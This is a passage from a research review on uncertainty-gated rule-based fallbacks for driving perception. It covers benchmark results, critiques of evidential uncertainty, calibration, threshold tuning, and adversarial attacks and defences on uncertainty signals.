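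Rule-based planners do well on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving records. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding a rule-based component to a learned planner raises its score substantially, and that such hybrids are the most effective class of planner on the benchmark. One hybrid, *SAH-Drive* (2025), switches between a learned and a rule-based planner based on how well their paths score and the type of driving situation.

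These results may exaggerate how good the rules are as a fallback. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that such planners receive the true positions of other road users. A planner that depends on correct perception is a poor fallback when the uncertainty comes from the car's cameras. The paper also notes that a leading rule-based planner scores its paths with nearly the same formula as the benchmark. Rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower when *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the benchmark's traffic with learned agents that react to the car.

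### The price of falling back too often

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, report the most discouraging result for fallbacks. Their network scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. As a comparison for their own method, they built a fallback that replaces the chosen path with the nearest of 20 conservative ones whenever an uncertainty value passes a threshold. They tried four ways of measuring uncertainty on about 12,000 real driving scenes:

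| | Network alone | With fallback, range over four measures |
|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 98.4 | 99.1–99.7 |
| Stays on the road | 97.8 | 99.2–99.5 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2–13.2 |
| Overall score | 90.3 | 63.1–65.9 |

The plans became safer, but the car hardly moved. Sima and colleagues conclude that such a system would need too much human intervention to be practical. They also found that the measure that best predicted failures triggered the fallback most often, so a better detector did not improve the score with this fallback.

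It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the threshold, because the paper's figures conflict. In a separate test of how well the same measures predict failures, the best one caught 62.8 percent of failures with an accuracy of 73.6 percent. Since 15.6 percent of scenes were failures, it must have raised an alarm on about 30 percent of scenes, and about two thirds of those alarms were false. Never raising an alarm would have given a higher accuracy of 84.4 percent.

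Replacing only 30 percent of the plans could not have lowered average progress below 56, even if each replaced plan had gone from full progress to none. The fallback must have taken over far more often for progress to drop to 8.2. The network also could not have averaged 90.3 if 15.6 percent of its scenes had received an overall score of zero, which is how the failure test defines a failure. The two tests must differ in some way that the paper does not explain. The results show how much an overactive fallback can hurt performance, but not what a well-tuned one would achieve.

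The test was also not closed loop, since the network planned four seconds ahead from each recorded scene. A car that falls back for half a second and then continues would lose far less progress than one that follows a cautious path for all four.

The paper's own method uses uncertainty to adjust the network slightly while the car drives, making the network's preferences between directions clearer, without handing control to a fallback. This raised the overall score to 92.6 and kept progress at 85.9. An uncertainty signal can therefore be useful without triggering a fallback, at least for planners of this kind.

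Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used predicted collision risk as the signal instead. They trained a small monitor to predict whether a planned path would lead to a collision, using the planner's internal data and its predictions for other road users. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders dangerous situations from real recordings, braking to a standstill when the predicted risk was high cut the collision rate of the driving network UniAD from 63.9 to 23.7 percent.

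On ordinary recordings, the monitor was much better at finding dangerous plans than dropout sampling, a general measure of uncertainty. About 8 percent of UniAD's plans came too close to another road user. At a threshold that caught half of these plans, 63 percent of the monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 13 percent for dropout sampling. A network can be unsure which of two safe paths to take, and a fallback triggered by general uncertainty would then brake unnecessarily.

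The NeuroNCAP result has the same weakness as the result from the Dallas recordings, with their many red lights, because braking was often the right response. The simulator concentrates on dangerous situations, and about half of the plans in it would have led to a collision. On the ordinary recordings, more than a third of the alarms were false at the threshold that caught half of the dangerous plans. A car that stopped at every alarm might avoid some crashes and cause others.

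### Rule-based agents that take over in danger

Other systems switch control to explicit rules when a situation meets set criteria for danger, regardless of the network's uncertainty. In *ML-MAS*, Al Shukairi and Cardoso (2023) added a rule-based agent to LAV, a pre-trained driving network, in CARLA. The agent receives the closest laser measurements in six directions, the car's speed and the state of nearby traffic lights, which the simulator supplies directly.

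The agent has seven plans, each with its own conditions. One brakes hard when something close ahead may cross the car's path. It holds the brake for longer at higher speeds, and during this time the system uses neither the network nor the agent. If the car has been stuck for three seconds, another plan tries to free it by reversing, turning or moving forward. The remaining plans deal with other obstacles, green lights that the network is slow to act on, and leaving a junction.

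On a benchmark of 36 long routes, the agent supplied 8.1 percent of the commands. Collisions fell from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre, and the driving score rose by 18.1 points. The car left the road slightly more often, by 0.01 times per kilometre. The plan for getting unstuck improved the score most, although it supplied only 0.3 percent of the commands. Much of the score increase therefore came from finishing routes, so the collision rate is better evidence of safety.

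Al Shukairi and Cardoso wrote the plans after watching where driving networks, mainly LAV, failed. When they attached the same plans to TransFuser, the driving score rose only from 44.8 to 48.4. Route completion increased from 85.9 to 98.2 percent, but the car broke more rules, and its infraction score worsened from 51.0 to 48.9. Hand-written takeover rules seem to depend on the weaknesses of the network they were written for, which could also be true of the Dallas rules.

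*A Dual-System Neuro-Symbolic Framework with Accident Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Amado and Cardoso, 2026) extends this system with a plan that slows the car when it is going too fast, then adds a second neural network to decide when the plan may run. That network estimates the risk of a collision from how the distances to nearby vehicles change. If the risk for either of the two closest vehicles exceeds 0.6, the agent receives a warning and can slow the car.

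The accident predictor thus gates a rule, though it measures danger, not uncertainty. The average driving score over five runs on three routes in one town was 56 for the earlier system, 78.1 with the new plan alone, and 99 with both the new plan and the predictor. The predictor also reduced the share of frames on which the agent intervened from 3.5–7.1 percent to 1.9–3.3 percent. This is a rare closed-loop case in which gating a rule gave better driving than leaving it always active, but it covers only three routes.

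On all 36 routes, the improvement was much smaller:

| | Earlier system | With slowing plan and predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collisions | 0.024 | 0 |
| Vehicle collisions | 0.191 | 0.132 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Red-light violations | 0.201 | 0.161 |
| Traffic jams | 0.050 | 0.084 |
| Route completion | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| Driving score | 42.6 | 48.5 |

Collisions of all three kinds combined fell by 23 percent, but the car hit fixed objects more often, got into more traffic jams and completed less of its routes. Wang and colleagues ran each system three times but reported only the run with the highest driving score, which makes both systems look better and leaves the variation between runs unknown. They also did not test the slowing plan without the predictor on the full benchmark, so the gate's own contribution there is unclear.

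The accident predictor gets the positions of other vehicles from the simulator. A real car would have to detect them with its own sensors, and a vehicle it failed to detect could not raise the predicted risk.

### Two driving systems in one car

Nvidia has developed a similar fallback for a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The software pairs a learned driving system with a classical one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator chooses between them, falling back to the classical system when it is not confident. The classical system can drive the car, whereas the Dallas rules correct one label at a time.

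The CLA's system is driver assistance, so the driver must still watch the road and take over when necessary. Huang's description does not make clear what the evaluator measures, where its threshold lies or how often the system falls back. No public test seems to compare the car's safety with and without the fallback.

Crash statistics alone would not show whether the fallback makes driving safer. If CLAs crashed less often than other cars, the reason could be the learned system, the classical one, the evaluator or the drivers. Crashes are also rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system crashes less than once in a million kilometres, a manufacturer would need three million kilometres without a crash, and comparing two versions of the system would take far more driving.

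Nvidia could learn more by reconstructing the moments when the evaluator falls back in a simulator, then letting each system drive on alone. Comparing how often only the learned system crashes with how often only the classical one does would show whether falling back prevents more crashes than it causes. The test should include handovers in the middle of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, where the system taking over must continue from a position it would not have reached on its own.

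### When every car is unsure at once

All the closed-loop tests above control one car at a time, so they cannot show what happens when many cars fall back at the same time. Waymo's robotaxis did this during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when they sent confirmation requests faster than people could answer them. City officials counted more than 1,500 stalled cars and reported that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

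The fallback in this incident was a person, so the incident is not evidence for or against logical rules. It does show that the average rate of requests is a poor guide to how much help a fleet needs. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 human helpers. Each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, only about four helpers are busy, and if the requests are independent, all 20 will almost never be needed at once.

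Now suppose the power fails and each car asks for help again after every three minutes of driving. The helpers can give 2,400 answers an hour, or one per car every 25 minutes, so each car would drive for three minutes and then wait for 22. With twice as many helpers, the cars would still be standing most of the time.

An on-board rule program avoids this queue, but the cars can still all react the same way at once. If the fallback is to stop, as in several of the systems above, a power cut or a sudden snowstorm could make a whole fleet stop within minutes. The stopped cars could block a junction or an ambulance, even if each car is safe on its own. Developers could test for this by simulating many copies of the car in one town and switching off all the traffic lights.

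## What happens when the network is wrong but confident?

When the network is wrong but confident, the gate stays shut, however clear the evidence from other cars. This puts a ceiling on what the rules can achieve:

$$
\text{share of errors fixed}=P(\text{flagged})\times P(\text{rule applies}\mid\text{flagged})\times P(\text{rule right}\mid\text{flagged, rule applies})
$$

All three probabilities refer to frames that the network has labelled wrongly. Suppose it makes 1,000 errors. The gate flags 600 of them (60 percent). A rule applies to 420 of the flagged frames (70 percent) and reaches the right conclusion on 378 of those (90 percent). The hybrid therefore fixes about 38 percent of the network's errors.

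| Change to the system | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| The rules are always right when they apply | 42% |
| The rules always apply and are always right | 60% |
| The gate flags every error, with the original rules | 63% |

Perfecting the rules' conclusions would fix another 42 errors, and flagging every error would fix another 252. The 400 errors that the gate never flags stay in the output however good the rules become. Lowering the threshold helps if the network's uncertainty on those errors is just below it. If their uncertainty is the lowest, the gate catches them only when the threshold is so low that it flags nearly every frame.

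Based on the counts inferred earlier, the gated Dallas rules fixed 78 of 110 missed red lights (71 percent), so each of the three shares must have been at least 71 percent. The test suited a gate because the added noise often made the detector uncertain as well as wrong. In the animal recordings, where the gate did not open on some frames, the hybrid fixed only about a third of the misses.

### Does low evidence mean a lack of knowledge?

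The share of errors that the gate flags depends on the uncertainty estimate, and several researchers doubt that evidential networks measure what they are supposed to. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful estimate by comparison with many ordinary networks, each trained on a different training set of the same size. Their predictions for a given input will differ because each network saw different examples. The spread of these predictions, which the paper calls the reference distribution, shows how much the answer depends on the training data. An evidential network should output a similar spread from a single training run.

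The training loss gives the network little reason to report high uncertainty. Suppose 70 percent of a set of similar-looking images show a red light, and the network outputs 0.7 for them. The loss of Sensoy and colleagues, without its penalty term, then averages 0.42 + 0.42/(*S* + 1), where *S* is the total of the α values and grows with the evidence the network reports. This is 0.458 when *S* is 10 and 0.424 when *S* is 100. Reporting more evidence always lowers the loss, however many such images the network has seen. Jürgens and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of losses, a sufficiently flexible network reaches a minimum by reporting no epistemic uncertainty on its training data.

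The penalty term prevents this collapse, but its weight, λ, determines how much total uncertainty the network outputs over the training set. Jürgens and colleagues call this total an "uncertainty budget". The designer sets it by choosing λ, although the right amount depends on the data.

One test of the argument used an artificial problem in which the chance of a positive label varied smoothly between 50 and 90 percent. The reference distribution came from drawing the training data 100 times, and it was compared with evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. Without the penalty, the networks' estimated uncertainty was almost zero. With it, the estimated range was wider but still far from the reference, especially for inputs outside the training range. The mismatch remained at every value of λ tested, from 0 to 0.5.

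The simulation is more persuasive here than the theorem about the penalty, which shows only that some value of λ gives the wrong answer for some input. Jürgens and colleagues also chose the reference distribution, and they do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty because it depends on the network design and the training method.

Measuring uncertainty by how much networks disagree misses some confident errors. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), a position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, argues that epistemic uncertainty includes bias as well as variance. Variance is the disagreement between networks trained on different data, and bias is the error they share. If no training set contains a flashing red light, a hundred networks may all classify it as "go". Their disagreement would be close to zero, so a system that applies its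 rules only when networks disagree would not override the error.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that when evidential methods do well on practical tasks, it is despite poor uncertainty estimates. Shen and colleagues suggest also accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. This would make a gate slower, and the Dallas team chose the evidential method for its speed.

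### Calibrating the uncertainty itself

Ordinary calibration compares single probabilities with actual frequencies. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) extends this comparison to methods that output a spread of probabilities. A method is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same spread, the true frequency equals the average of that spread. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires the match across all inputs with the same average.

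Suppose that on one group of frames, half the networks in an ensemble give a 20 percent probability of red and the other half give 40 percent. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01. If 30 percent of the lights are red, the average squared distance between the individual predictions and the truth is also 0.01, so the ensemble disagrees by exactly as much as it should. If 60 percent are red, that distance is 0.10, ten times what the variance suggests. In general,

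$$
\text{average squared error}=\text{variance}+(\text{true frequency}-\text{average prediction})^2
$$

Hoarau's error measure groups inputs with similar predictions and averages the gap between the squared error and the variance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this measure was about 0.01 or less for dropout sampling and deep ensembles, and about 0.04 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Methods with similar accuracy could therefore differ considerably in how trustworthy their uncertainty was. Hoarau did not test evidential networks, but cites earlier criticism that they are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

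According to one of Hoarau's theorems, if a method is epistemically calibrated, its spread adds no information about the label beyond the average. For example, frames with α = (3, 1) and frames with α = (30, 10) both get a 75 percent probability of red, but their epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 and 0.05 respectively. If the network is calibrated, three quarters of the lights are red in both groups. A gate that opened only for the first group would therefore choose frames that were no more likely to be wrong than those in the second, and it would find errors no better than a gate that used the top probability alone.

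Epistemic uncertainty can therefore help predict errors only where this kind of calibration fails. Calibration may well fail on unfamiliar animals, because a test on familiar classes does not measure it there. Dropout sampling was among the best-calibrated methods on CIFAR-10, yet in the road-map benchmark of Yu and colleagues it detected deer no better than chance. The networks and data differed, but a good result on familiar photographs does not show that a method can detect unfamiliar objects.

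### Is a good ranking enough?

A defender of the Dallas design could accept all of this and still argue that the gate only needs uncertainty to be higher on frames the network gets wrong than on those it gets right, even if the values don't faithfully measure ignorance. Jürgens and colleagues concede this for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where only relative values matter, and suggest that it explains why evidential methods often do well at that task. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, likewise write that evidential uncertainties are often well ranked in practice.

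The reply is right in principle, but it does not support a fixed threshold like the one in the Dallas animal tests. If longer training doubles the total α from 20 to 40 on every frame, the epistemic uncertainty of a two-class network falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The ranking stays the same, but a gate with a threshold of 0.08 goes from always open to always shut. This could easily happen, because in the simulations by Jürgens and colleagues the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the training data, though more slowly with a penalty. Engineers would have to set the threshold again after each retraining, for example at a fixed percentile of the uncertainty values on a validation set.

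The ranking also has to be good on the inputs that matter. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the standard evidential method produced poor rankings in heavy snow, and for deer when it was trained without stand-in animals. In these cases, the poor ranking matters more than the critics' theoretical objections. Yu and colleagues add that there is little established literature on uncertainty estimation for top-down maps, and that methods for camera images are not simple to extend to them.

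### What a threshold can repair

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers distinguish two properties of confidence. In the position paper *Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to machines. They argue that AI systems should have metacognition, the ability to monitor their own performance and decide how much computation to use on each problem. The Dallas gate is a simple version of metacognition.

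Sensitivity is how far confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Bias, in the psychological work they cite, is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. (The paper's own one-line definition of bias could be mistaken for a description of sensitivity.) Consider three networks:

| Network | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Can a threshold separate them? |
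|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but sensitive | 99% | 95% | Yes, at 97% |
| Underconfident but sensitive | 70% | 55% | Yes, at 60% |
| Insensitive, right on 80% of frames | 80% | 80% | No |

The third network is perfectly calibrated, since it is right as often as its confidence implies, but a gate can't use that confidence to separate its right outputs from its wrong ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this poor sensitivity. It can fix bias, and it completely fixes the severe bias of the first network.

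Adjusting the threshold can correct for biased confidence only if the bias stays the same. Suppose the first network's confidence in rain is 93 percent when it is right and 80 percent when it is wrong. Its confidence drops when it is wrong in both wet and dry weather, but no single threshold works for both. At 97 percent, the rules override the network on every rainy frame, and at 90 percent, they miss every error in dry weather. The system would need a threshold for each condition, or an uncertainty signal that changes less with the weather.

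Chuprov and colleagues, who include Shakarian, also repeat the earlier warning that accurate error detection can make results worse if the replacement labels are poor. Their position paper does not test this. Its case study examines how well the system excluded bad contributions to a medical image classifier trained jointly by 20 participants, four of whom supplied false labels.

The paper offers a formula for deciding whether self-monitoring is worthwhile. It adds up the errors, the resources each call uses and the overhead of the monitor, then compares the total with that of a system that treats every input alike. For the Dallas gate, the overhead would come from computing the uncertainty estimate.

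### When the same rain hides the light and the traffic

The ceiling formula uses conditional probabilities because one cause can affect all three shares. Multiplying their overall averages can give too optimistic a figure. Suppose half of the network's errors come from glare on the traffic light and half from heavy rain. Glare leaves the crossing cars visible but often produces a confident mistake. Rain makes the network unsure but also hides the cars:

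| Cause of the error | Flagged | Rule applies | Fixed, if the rules are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the light | 30% | 80% | 22% |
| Heavy rain | 90% | 20% | 16% |
| Both, equally common | 60% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the averages in the last row gives 27 percent, but the actual figure is 19 percent because the gate mostly opens where the rules have no evidence and stays shut where they could have helped.

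The Dallas design is exposed to this problem because the light detector and the rules use the same car cameras. The gated tests could not measure it because they had noise only in the light detector. Kimbrell and colleagues also assume that any collective behaviour the system detects is real, so their procedure has no step for checking that behaviour when the images are poor.

In the team's rainy recording with the rules always active, the rules recovered all but one of the red lights that the network missed, according to the inferred counts. This is some evidence that simulated rain can ruin the light detector while leaving the crossing cars visible. Real spray and darkness may hide the cars too, and the team gives no results for the vehicle detector in bad weather.

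A single blocked camera should be less serious. Mud on the front camera could block the light detector's entire view, but the neighbouring cameras cover the edges of that view. This leaves a blind sector only 30 degrees wide straight ahead, about 16 metres across at a distance of 30 metres. If its map network can cope with a missing image, the system could still detect vehicles entering the junction from either side, but it might not see a stopped car directly ahead. The crossing rule would then keep much of its evidence, while the stopped-vehicle rule would lose nearly all of it.

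Detecting traffic with a different sensor, such as radar, would make shared failures less likely. Radar cannot read the colour of a light, but in rain that blurs a camera image it can still measure the position and speed of other vehicles, which is most of what the crossing rule needs. However, the gate calls the rules only when the network is uncertain, so if a camera fault produces a confident "go", the radar evidence goes unused unless a separate check for blocked cameras can also call the rules.

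### Interference with the gate

The failures described so far happen by accident, but someone who wants to mislead the car could also search for inputs on which the uncertainty signal fails. Researchers study this with adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that a person would hardly notice.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four kinds of network that output Dirichlet distributions, including the evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues. They altered CIFAR-10 images so that the networks would mislabel them, without trying to affect the uncertainty, and then measured whether uncertainty could separate the altered images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an AUPR of 50 percent. The evidential network scored between 42 and 48, and two of the other methods fell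 to about 31 under the strongest changes. A score of 31 is close to the lowest possible and means that nearly all the altered images had lower uncertainty than the originals, so rules that override the network only when it is uncertain would have been applied mostly to the originals.

The team also attacked the network's uncertainty estimates directly. The network had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images, which resembled its training data, from photographs of house numbers, which did not. These are the evidential network's AUPR scores as the changes grew, where random guessing would score about 28.

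| Size of the change | Familiar images altered to look unfamiliar | Unfamiliar images altered to look familiar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 62.4 | 58.2 |
| 0.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

A change of 0.5, if spread evenly, alters each colour value in the image by only about 1 percent of its range. Making unfamiliar images look familiar would stop the rules from overriding the network when an animal is ahead, while making familiar images look unfamiliar would let the rules override it on an empty road.

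Forcing the gate open does limited damage in the Dallas design, because at worst the rule layer is always active. A system that hands control to a person or stops the car is more vulnerable, since the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's helpers even without an attack. If the threshold is tied to recent average uncertainty, interference can instead keep the gate closed. For example, if interference doubles the average from 0.2 to 0.4, a blurred light with an uncertainty of 0.3 no longer opens the gate.

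These experiments represent a worst case. The researchers knew the networks' internal workings and could change individual pixels, whereas someone trying to fool a car from the roadside has to cope with weather, distance and a moving camera. The images were also much smaller than those from a car's camera.

The rules treat the behaviour of two vehicles as evidence about a light or an obstacle, so drivers could create false evidence by coordinating their movements, without altering the images. The vehicles are real and clearly visible, so an uncertainty estimate for the vehicle detector would give no warning. The gate offers some protection because staged behaviour can change the output only while the network is unsure, whereas it could mislead an always-active layer on any eligible frame. If the rules can only add reports of red lights and obstacles, the likely result is an unnecessary stop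 rather than a car running a red light.

### Defences that researchers have tested

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Kopetzki and colleagues found that it made the predicted labels of Dirichlet-based networks more robust but did not help any of the networks detect attacks. They also tried training on images altered to change the network's uncertainty, and on images with random noise.

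To judge these defences, they used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's answers. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size will reverse the decision between "familiar" and "unfamiliar". The table gives the share of images that the evidential network classified correctly with such a guarantee, at a medium level of noise:

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
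|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 48% |
| With random noise | 57% | 74% |
| With attacks on the label | 84% | 8% |
| With attacks on the uncertainty | 23% | 92% |

Both kinds of attack training mostly replaced one type of error with another. In a car, the network in the third row would fail to trigger the rules for most strange objects, and the one in the fourth would trigger them in most ordinary scenes. Random noise gave the best balance for this network at this noise level, but no defence consistently reduced the share of images with a guaranteed wrong answer. The results also depend on the threshold, which the team chose separately for each network.

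Six years later, Sournac and colleagues found a similar problem in newer forms of adversarial training. A method could classify more attacked images correctly and still get worse at assigning high uncertainty to its remaining errors. With three strong methods, a system that tolerated 5 percent risk could accept only 18 to 26 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A car with such a gate would need its fallback for most images during an attack.

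One remedy, evidential adversarial training, looks for the small change to each training image that most alters the network's evidence, then trains the network to give nearly the same evidence for both versions. Accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images rose to 71.8 percent, from 70.3 percent for the best previous trade-off. A score for errors that escape rejection fell from 7.68 to 6.52 (lower is better). Despite these gains, the network still mislabelled more than 40 percent of attacked images. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of evidential networks can become ineffective when the penalty on wrong evidence is poorly weighted, so the defence may need careful tuning.

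A network may correctly give an unfamiliar image low confidence, but become confident when someone alters the image slightly. The training method in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) provably limits confidence around such images, and the guarantees carried over to unfamiliar datasets not used in training. This would help a gate with strange objects, but not with a familiar traffic light that the network misreads.

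A gate can also use signals other than confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a network keeps the same label when an image changes slightly. Under attacks of increasing strength, this consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73. The network's top probability scored 0.37, 0.11 and 0.02, so under the strongest attack the network was almost always more confident about an attacked image than a clean one. Measuring how far the network's internal representation moved worked better, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. The attacks were not designed to defeat these measures, and stronger ones that adapt to them remain untested. Each altered copy also needs another pass through the network, the same kind of extra computation that ruled out dropout sampling for the Dallas system.

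None of these defences addresses staged traffic. Requiring five crossing cars instead of two would make false evidence harder to produce, but the rules would apply on fewer frames and so could fix fewer errors. A developer could measure that loss by rerunning the rules on existing recordings with each minimum group size.
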